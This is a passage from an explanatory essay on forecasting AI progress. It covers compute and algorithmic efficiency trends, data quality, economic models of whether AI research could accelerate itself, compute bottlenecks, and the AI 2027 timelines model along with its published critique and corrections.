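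If efficiency gains depend on scale, a halt in compute growth would slow progress both directly and by reducing those gains. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates the reduction from an earlier version of the paper, which had somewhat higher figures. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400x between 2017 and 2025, doubling every 7 months. For training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155x, doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to Transformers. A forecaster who assumed no compute growth but kept the usual 3x a year for algorithms would expect effective compute to triple each year. If efficiency doubled only every 13 months, effective compute would slightly less than double each year.

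Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and efficiency. With compute fixed at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising efficiency further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the developer gets more compute.

They also reply that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected large runs. If compute stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it at the frontier, where companies have never had to stop scaling. The past record therefore gives forecasters little reason to assume that efficiency would keep improving at its present pace without more compute.

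### How much of the progress is better data

In February 2026, Ho noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so scale cannot explain everything. He thinks better data is the likelier explanation. Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese family of models that performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, even though he considers their architectures and training methods practically identical. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

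Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence, and proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute to see which change helps more. Patel and Han did this with public designs and data sets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by 12.0x, and better models by 3.7x. These gains overlap, because the combined gain was 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years, which is less than the 44x from multiplying the two.

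This is good evidence for Millidge's claim about small models. The same may not be true of large ones, which have room to absorb mediocre text and may lose more from having less data than they gain from cleaner data. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Many innovations kept very large runs from breaking down, and an experiment with small runs doesn't measure that benefit. Their test also consisted mostly of easy multiple-choice questions, so it shows little about programming or research.

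The source of the gains affects how long they can last. Most of the data sets in the experiment are selections from the same scrape of the web, and filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much. Further gains have to come from new material, such as worked examples from experts, simulated workplaces where models can practise, or text that other models generate. Millidge reports that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each have annual revenue of around $1 billion. If progress depends on buying examples for one skill after another, it could be fast in programming and slow in fields where good examples are scarce. That possibility lengthened his timelines slightly.

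Models can supply some of the data themselves. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. But someone has to train the teacher first, so distillation helps followers catch up more than it helps leaders advance. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that AI could still speed up its own development if data were scarce, but more slowly.

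### From slower compute growth to later dates

Whitfill and colleagues turn the dependence on compute into dates. They start from two observations about the years up to 2025: time horizons grew at a constant rate, and so did the total compute that OpenAI used for research and training. They then assume two relationships:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute C. In the second, the speed at which efficiency improves depends on experimental compute E. The exponent λ sets how much running extra experiments helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

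The argument has four steps.

1. Dividing the second relationship by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate stays steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which means that A grows λ/β times as fast as E.
2. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of A and C. Multiplying that sum by γ, the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute, gives the growth rate of the horizon.
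3. If companies divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate, g. The growth rate of the horizon is then γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.
4. Since the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, γ × (1 + λ/β) must have been constant too. If it remains so, halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon, and a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14.

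To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in nearly a straight line with a slope, γ, of about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

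Their estimate of algorithmic efficiency uses the same value of γ. A horizon that doubles every 7 months grows 3.3x a year, which requires roughly a 14-fold annual rise in effective compute. Training compute grew about 4x a year, leaving a factor of about 3.5 for better algorithms.

The second relationship does not include labour. In this model, a company that added a million automated researchers would not improve efficiency any faster unless it also had more compute for experiments. The model thus excludes a software-only explosion by assumption, as Whitfill and colleagues state, so its results are not evidence against one. They also tried a version that includes human staff but not AI researchers, in which halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%.

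The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then reach 50% success on tasks that take a person a month in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. It would reach 80% success on them 7 years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow period. If returns to compute are shrinking, as the flattening line may indicate, the delays would be longer still. Even 50% success on week-long tasks would come 7 years late instead of 2.

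Progress since 2024 fits the model poorly. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 8x a year, up from 3.3x before. If the ratio between the two growth rates were constant, compute growth would have had to rise from about 4x a year to 11x. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing 3.3x a year. One company's compute can grow faster than the world's for a while, but reasoning models more likely caused most of the acceleration, by improving capability in a way that the model's constant ratio doesn't allow for.

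Faster progress before 2028 would also shorten the delay. If horizons double every four months, they reach a work month at 50% success before the projected slowdown, and at 80% success soon after it starts. At the older doubling time of 196 days, they would reach the 80% target well into the slowdown, so slower compute growth would delay it much more. The seven-year delay is therefore a serious objection to forecasts based on the long-run trend, but less so to those based on the recent trend.

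### Money, power and chips

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if training compute keeps growing 5x a year until 2030, the largest models will use about 3,000 times as much as today's. Hardware that improves 1.5x a year would account for less than 8x of that increase over five years. The remaining factor of about 400 would have to come from buying more chips, running them for longer or taking them from other work.

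Chip supply is growing 3.3x a year, more slowly than training compute, so the largest training runs can keep outgrowing it only by using a larger share of the chips. There is some room for this, because experiments used far more of OpenAI's research compute than final training runs did, but developers need those experiments to find better algorithms.

Money sets a more distant limit. A company that spends $10 billion on hardware this year and raises its spending 2.5x annually would spend nearly $1 trillion in the fifth year from now. This arithmetic allows for several more years of expansion, but the present rate is hard to extend through the 2030s without first assuming that AI transforms the economy.

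Data centres need sites and grid connections that local communities can oppose, so supplying them with power depends on permission as well as engineering. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by The Economist of $85 billion in American data-centre projects cancelled over three years. Developers can move a cancelled project elsewhere, so the total overstates the capacity permanently lost. But a one-year delay still matters when the trend requires compute to grow four- or fivefold each year.

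The main reply to these limits is that AI now earns money. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that revenue is growing around 3x a year, with Anthropic an outlier, and Todd's estimate for early 2026 was an annualised 8x. Both rates exceed the 2.5x annual growth in hardware spending. If revenue now covers a third of a company's spending, and spending grows 2.5x a year, revenue would catch up in about six years at 3x growth and about one year at 8x. It would take longer to cover all spending in practice, because part of the revenue pays for serving customers.

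Because most of the spending still depends on investors' expectations, this loop between revenue and spending can also run in reverse. If new models disappoint or regulation delays their release, revenue grows more slowly and companies can afford fewer chips, which slows development of the next models. Revenue growth at the rate Todd estimates would make a slowdown in 2028 less likely. The OpenAI projection behind the seven-year delay predates that growth, so anyone using the delay should first check whether the company still expects its compute growth to slow after 2028.

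## Testing whether AI research can speed itself up

The forecasts of a compute slowdown in the last section assumed no automated researchers. If AI does a growing share of the research, algorithmic efficiency could keep rising, or rise faster, while hiring and chip purchases stay flat. Good's argument depends on this happening, but he gave no way to check whether it would. Economists can now state the conditions it would require, because they already had a model of how research effort turns into progress.

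### A model of research without AI

Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain innovation in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, where it resembles the equation for experimental compute in the last section:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, which in the original model meant the number of researchers. As before, β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. The parameter λ now sets how much extra research effort helps, and it is below 1 if people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

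Suppose a team of fixed size takes one year to double efficiency. If β is zero, every later doubling also takes a year, so growth is exponential. If β is 0.5, the next three doublings take 1.4, 2 and 2.8 years, and progress continues but keeps slowing. If β is −0.5, past discoveries make new ones easier, and the next three doublings take 0.7, 0.5 and 0.35 years. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 years.

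In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, β is positive, and historical studies of software and AI algorithms suggest it is positive there too. A fixed team of people therefore wouldn't produce accelerating progress, so any acceleration has to come from AI adding to the research effort.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues add two links to the model. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Let v be the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in efficiency, and u the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in capability.

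A 1% gain in efficiency then raises research effort by u × v per cent, which speeds up discovery by λ × u × v per cent. The same gain makes the next ideas harder to find, which slows percentage growth by β per cent. Progress speeds up if the first effect is larger than the second, that is, if λ × u × v exceeds β. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition:

(λ/β) × u × v > 1

The first term, λ/β, is the return to research. It is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort goes up by 1% and stays there.

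The product of the three terms is the strength of the loop. Below 1, if human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed, AI's help doesn't keep up with the growing difficulty of research, and the growth rate falls. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. Above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the last, and the acceleration sustains itself. All three terms can change as AI improves, so a loop whose strength rises above 1 this year might later fall below it.

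Taken literally, models in which the loop stays above 1 imply that efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that this is harder to achieve than these models imply, because each pass through the loop takes time. If the first generation of AI takes six months to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year. That is impossible if training and testing a new model always takes at least a month. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but efficiency would not become infinite at any finite date.

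### Putting numbers into the condition

Two growth rates are enough to estimate the return to research. By the same reasoning as in the last section, when efficiency grows at a steady rate, it grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of 3x a year for efficiency growth. The number of staff at the leading companies has grown 2x to 3x a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3x, so they put the growth of research effort at about 3x as well. The return to research, λ/β, is then ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

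For v, they measure capability in ECI points. Each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute is associated with a gain of about 6.5 points, the same slope as the 15 points per tenfold increase given earlier. They assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equivalent amount of extra compute would. The evidence that some algorithms need scale counts against this assumption.

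They have almost no evidence for u, so they calculate how large it would have to be. With a return to research of 1 and a v of 6.5, u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point must increase research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

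A rough comparison with the past two years gives a lower estimate of the loop's strength. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI made software engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a 4x uplift from Claude Mythos Preview. If research effort really rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9%, per point. The strength of the loop would then be 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56.

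A loop of that strength can still add substantially to progress. Each round of improvement adds 0.56 times as much as the one before, as in the series of shrinking gains that undercut Good's argument, so the total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times the first gain. Extra staff and chips would therefore eventually bring 2.3 times the percentage gain in efficiency that they would without the loop. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic doesn't establish that the loop's strength has passed 1, because the company's outside inputs were still growing and AI was multiplying their effect.

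The return to research is as uncertain as the estimates of efficiency growth used to calculate it. The table holds growth in research effort at 3x a year and varies only efficiency growth.

| Efficiency growth per year | Return to research | Value of u needed | Loop strength if u is 0.087 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 3x | 1 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 10x | 2.1 | 0.07 | 1.18 |

Halving the return to research doubles the threshold, to about 31% more research effort per point. But with the 10x efficiency growth that Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers most likely, the loop would already be above 1. Research effort has probably also grown faster than 3x since coding agents arrived, which would lower the return. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and they don't think it rules out a long and rapid acceleration.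 The table supports their caution, because specialists defend some estimates of efficiency growth that put the loop above 1 and others that put it below 1.

### How far off is the 9%?

Cunningham and colleagues consider the 4x figure very likely too high. Staff estimated their own gains, and research as a whole can speed up much less than people do at their own tasks, because it also uses compute. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. If research effort responds to labour in that proportion, a fourfold rise in labour multiplies research effort by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. This works out to 3% per ECI point and lowers the loop's strength to 0.19.

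Naam reaches a similar result with his own model. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A loop with a strength of 0.19 would have to be about 5.3 times stronger to reach 1, which is near the lower end of his range.

On the other hand, an average over two years is weak evidence about the latest models, and the condition depends on how much the next ECI point will help researchers. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so u has probably been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests its researchers found the agents far more useful than before.

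By October, Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model reported a 12x gain, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). A true doubling of research effort would meet the 15% threshold if fewer than 4.5 ECI points separated the two models. But the numbers came from informal polls, which METR considers very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

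Research spending provides a check that doesn't rely on anyone's impression of their own speed, because a company that spends sensibly will put a larger share of its budget into an input that contributes more to its research. In the version of the model that Cunningham and colleagues use for this, u is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number for how far better AI can replace more AI. Older estimates of that number range from 0.15 to 0.3, so for u to reach 0.15, running AI researchers would have to take up between half and all of the research budget. No company publishes this share. OpenAI's must have started very small, given the 100-fold increase in six months, so it could still be well short of half.

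The estimates of how well better AI substitutes for more AI date from 2023, and estimates from newer models might be higher. Even so, the spending share would be more informative than another survey, because a company has to pay for the compute whether or not its staff correctly judge how much it helps them.

### When one part of the work won't speed up

Suppose a tenth of a research project can't go any faster. If AI does the rest 10 times as fast, the project takes 19% of its former time, a gain of 5.3x. At 100 times as fast the gain is 9.2x, and it can't exceed 10x however fast the AI is. In the condition, u falls towards zero as the slow tenth takes up nearly all the remaining time. The bottleneck can therefore stop an explosion while still letting research speed up by almost ten times.

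Experimental compute is the most disputed bottleneck. Sceptics argue that researchers eventually have to test even well-chosen ideas in large training runs. Others argue that better researchers need fewer runs, because they design experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, fixed compute caps what any amount of labour can achieve.

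Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress would explode once AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, it explodes when the return to research exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, it explodes only when β is negative, which would mean ideas get easier to find. They consider that implausible because a fixed team of humans could then set off an explosion without any AI.

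To estimate σ, they looked at how far companies shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to wages. A large shift would mean that compute substitutes easily for staff. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute per employee rose so much that they estimated σ at 2.58, well inside the range where an explosion is possible.

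They then measured the same purchases as a number of experiments, each near the size of the company's largest models. Those models had grown so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each computation became cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

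The two estimates contradict each other because we can't tell from the data how large an experiment has to be before its result can be trusted. The first estimate is closer to the truth if small experiments predict large runs well, and the second is closer if they don't.

Limited data also weaken the estimates, mostly the second. Whitfill and Wu had one reported ratio of research compute to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run was always the same. They also took some wages from job advertisements and couldn't separate researchers from other staff. Neither result should change a forecast much.

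Better evidence would have to come from AI companies. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes wide disagreement among experts about how much AI progress would accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly vary how much labour and compute its teams get, then compare their results. An easier method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff alone would add almost nothing, compute is already the bottleneck.

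Human judgement could hold research back in the same way, if people still have to decide which experiments are worth running. In Benjamin Jones's model, from *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit the result. A test by Anthropic suggests that the share is growing. When its staff compared research decisions by people and by Claude, the 2025 models won half the time and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time. However, the test covers individual decisions, and a research programme depends on a long series of them whose results may take months to appear.

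### Growth spurts

AI could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Suppose a model's running costs are split equally between two processes, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%. Even making it free cuts the total by only 50%, so overall efficiency can at most double. Progress would look explosive while the first process improved, then stall unless AI also learned to improve the second.

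Some parts of the system have little room to improve. If *kernels*, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, already use 50% of the chip's capacity, research can at most double their efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much further.

The easy gains are mostly in work where ideas are quick and cheap to test. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, therefore expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software that connects a model to its tools. They expect less from agents in pretraining, where testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive. This comparison is heuristic rather than measured. If it is right, early reports of AI improving AI will come from the areas where gains run out first, and forecasters who extrapolate from them will overestimate future progress.

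Adding more agents also has limits. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam reviews experiments with many agents working in parallel. The agents solve large numbers of problems faster, but on harder problems the gains from extra agents shrink quickly and may stop altogether. This amounts to a low λ, which matters because automated research would start with a huge increase in researchers, whereas estimates of the historical return to research come from companies that added people over years. Naam accepts that he has few experiments to go on and that better ways of dividing the work could change the result.

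The most direct evidence on bottlenecks comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and reported no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. This evidence is also the hardest to check, since Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis from the published report, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The finding is a reason to doubt that progress will soon stall, but it is little help in forecasting 2030.

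### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Many forecasters are more interested in what happens once AI does all the research than in today's loop. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. If efficiency doubles, so does the number of researchers, and u × v is 1 even if each researcher is no more capable than before. Provided compute for experiments isn't a bottleneck, the condition for progress to accelerate is then just that the return to research exceeds 1.

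Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson think AI research can probably speed itself up. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they compare the pace of software progress with growth in the number of human researchers, and find that software has likely improved faster than the research effort has grown. In their model, the first AI able to replace all human researchers could lead to dramatically better AI within months, without any new chips.

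Much of the case against them rests on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), a study by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. The number of transistors on a chip has grown a steady 35% a year for about half a century. But *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder*, from New Things Under the Sun, recounts that sustaining this rate took nearly 20 times as many researchers by the end of that period as in 1971. Research effort on corn and soybeans grew between 6-fold and more than 20-fold, while yields rose no faster than before.

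These results show only that β is positive, meaning that ideas got harder to find in both industries. A 20-fold rise in research over four or five decades is growth of 6% to 7.5% a year. Chip density grew about five times as fast, so the return to research in semiconductors was around 5, far above the threshold of 1. For the return in farming to exceed 1, crop yields would have had to grow by more than the research behind them, but they rose far less than sixfold. So a similar feedback loop would have died out only in farming.

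Garicano and Imas apply the argument to AI research itself. In Noahpinion's summary, they accept that progress has accelerated but point to its rising cost. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Unlike Bloom's, their evidence is about AI research. But Eth and Davidson also accept that ideas get harder to find, and the cost per unit of progress rises whenever β is positive, even if the return to research is 2 or 5.

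The two sides therefore differ on λ/β, the return to research, in large part because they count different things as research effort. Suppose efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers in the field grows 1.5x. Dividing ln 3 by ln 1.5 gives a return of 2.7, and an explosion looks likely. If research effort also includes the companies' growing stocks of chips, and so grows 3x a year, the return is 1 and the outcome is borderline. Including chips fits a software-only explosion better, because experimental compute contributed to past progress and would stop growing in that scenario.

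Dwarkesh Patel's case for an explosion, quoted on Noahpinion, leaves out the return to research. Patel expects each automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human, because it thinks faster and never stops. With a return of 1, a one-off 50-fold increase in research effort would eventually make efficiency 50 times higher than it would otherwise have been. That is about three and a half years of progress at 3x a year, an enormous change if it came quickly. Whether it would lead to another jump of the same size depends on the return to research.

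### Loops that run through the economy

Everything so far holds the supply of chips fixed, which leaves out the slower loop in which AI revenue pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up, so only their sum has to exceed 1. A software loop of 0.56 would need more than 0.44 from the economic loops.

Nobody has estimated the economic loops properly, but figures from earlier sections give a sense of scale. If a company's revenue grows 3x in a year while its models gain 15 ECI points, revenue rises about 7% per point. If capability caused all of that growth, and spending on chips rose in step with revenue, the loop through training compute would add 0.07 × 6.5, or nearly 0.5, which would bring the total just above 1. Both assumptions are generous, since companies also win customers for things their models could already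 do, and chip factories can't expand at will. With the lower estimate of 0.19 for the software loop, the total would be about 0.7.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these economic loops with a technological one, in which progress in one field of research helps the others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the outcome if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, it doesn't predict a calendar date for the singularity. A World Commerce Review column on the work, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, gives the test for explosive growth as whether each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately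 returns more than a dollar of output.

Accelerating progress is more likely if feedback loops in chip design and chip production add to the one in software, but those loops take longer. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. It gives about 65% for better chip designs alone and about 80% for building more chips. These figures are judgements, though the higher figure for chip technology than for software fits the high returns that Bloom and colleagues found in semiconductors. New software can be in use within days, while a new chip has to be designed and manufactured, and more chips eventually require more factories and power stations. A forecast of an explosion within months therefore has to rely on the software loop, which has the lowest odds, while a forecast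 that allows a decade can include all three loops.

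## Reading a model that gives a date

Even with a precise estimate of the feedback loop's strength, a forecaster needs a measure of progress, a level on that measure that counts as the milestone, and a rate of growth to get a year. The earlier dates for a one-month task came from a time horizon, a threshold of 167 hours and a doubling time. Published models are far more elaborate, but their dates usually still depend mostly on one or two of these choices. A reader can find them by changing one choice at a time and seeing how far the date moves.

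### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast transformative AI from the amount of computation that training it might take. Nobody had built such a system, so she based her estimates on biology. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 32 years, which is about 10⁹ seconds. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need about the same number. Her highest estimate, about 10⁴¹, covers the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to figures in between, which assume that a network about as powerful as a brain would need many more examples than a person does.

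She then projected when a developer could afford each amount, allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Her median date was 2050.

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If effective compute triples every year, crossing that range takes 36 years, but at the recent rate of about 11-fold a year, it takes 16. Cotra's date therefore depended on her projections of budgets, chips and algorithms as well as on the comparison with brains.

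### Letting AI help before it can do everything

Tom Davidson's takeoff model includes an effect that Cotra's leaves out, which is that AI speeds up its own development on the way to the milestone. The model divides research on AI software and chips into many tasks, and a central parameter is how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Once AI does half the tasks, people can put twice as much effort into the other half. Research speeds up, effective compute grows faster, and AI takes over more tasks. If the increase in compute needed to go from 20% to 100% is large, AI starts helping long before it can do everything, so full automation comes sooner than it would without that help.

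Epoch AI's GATE model also includes the wider economy, where the gains from automation pay for more compute. With its median parameters, it puts human-level AI in 2034.

Davidson's model gave 2040 with its original settings. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and updating those inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s without changing the model's causal account. Both models kept Cotra's method of estimating the compute requirement from the brain, which later forecasters replaced with trends in what AI can do.

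### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 with a model by Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and their colleagues. The model's milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

Their simpler method, time-horizon extension, started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that doubled every 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose a horizon that would correspond to a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months and Lifland's was 10 years. They gave roughly equal weight to an exponential curve and to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

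The table below uses different values for that 10%. It assumes 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year, and leaves out any help from AI with research.

| Reduction in each successive doubling time | Time to a 1.5-month horizon | Time to a 10-year horizon | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
| 5% | 36 months | 51 months | After 90 months |
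| 10% | 29 months | 37 months | After 45 months |
| 15% | 24 months | 28 months | After 30 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. This delays the milestone by 28 months on the exponential curve, but by only 8 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. So the shape of the curve can matter more than a large disagreement about what a superhuman coder must be able to do.

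The model then shortened these times on the assumption that AI would speed up research as it improved. In Lifland's median settings, the speed-up rose from 1.1x at the start to 8.5x when the superhuman coder arrived. As a result, growth was faster than exponential even in the "exponential" version.

The forecasters preferred a more complicated method, benchmarks and gaps. It began with the date when AI would match the best human performance on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. Next it extended the time-horizon trend to tasks of about half a month. Finally it added time for the remaining differences between tests and real work, such as larger and more complicated codebases. The median estimates for these final steps came to 24.5 months, compared with about 18 months for the time-horizon step. Much of the forecast therefore depended on direct judgements about how long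 it would take to solve problems that AI had not yet reached.

### The critique and what the forecasters conceded

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who examined the code as well as the written explanation. He objected mainly to the faster-than-exponential curve, which becomes infinite after 45 months whatever the starting point. When a Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters had treated the 10% reduction as certain and had not explained why they chose it.

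The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. It thinks the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so a much weaker AI would be at an earlier, slower point on the same curve. This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't justify the 10%.

For that, the group relies on the familiar arguments that an AI better than people at every length of task would have an infinite horizon, and that planning skills carry over from one long task to another. titotal doubts that longer tasks get easier for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones. Lifland tested his intuition by estimating how hard successive doublings would be before he saw what his answers implied for the curve, and they implied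 that it rose too steeply at short horizons. He kept the curve because he found no better one that was equally simple, but later used a median reduction of 8%.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The forecasters found that this came largely from a mistake in their code. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the program gave a research speed-up of √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06x. They had meant to apply that calculation only to the part of the speed-up above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87x. Correcting the mistake delayed the median by about nine months.

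The written explanation of the other method described fitting an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, but the code never used the result. Instead, each forecaster entered a date range by hand. The fitted curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said that the fit had informed his estimate. titotal first called the presentation a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the hand-entered ranges in a table, but still considered the presentation misleading. The fit also assumed that AI would eventually pass human level, because the forecasters set the curve's ceiling at a score of 2.0, well above the 1.5 they attributed to the best human.

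The broadest objection titotal raises is that the data are too sparse to choose between very different futures, even with a model that has no mistakes. He fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters. They matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible argument, which put a superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. The two fastest, one of which used *AI 2027*'s own method with Jurkovic's median settings, reached Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2026. That date has passed without a superhuman coder, but the other four curves still cover a very wide range.

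The AI Futures Project agreed with this point and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding errors. The corrections and a few smaller improvements moved the median of the time-horizon method, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters point out that this is still substantial, but a model whose median moves 27 months after corrections can't support a forecast of a particular year.

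### The AI Futures Model

The group published a replacement, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It first predicts when an automated coder will arrive, again by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. It then follows the growth of AI's research taste until a "superhuman AI researcher" makes human researchers unnecessary. In the last stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or progress slows.

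With Lifland's median settings, the new model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder in December 2031. That is about 5 years later than the old time-horizon method's date on the faster-than-exponential curve (January 2027), and about 3¼ years later than its date on the exponential curve (September 2028).

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
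| New parameter estimates, mostly about how time horizons grow | 1 year |
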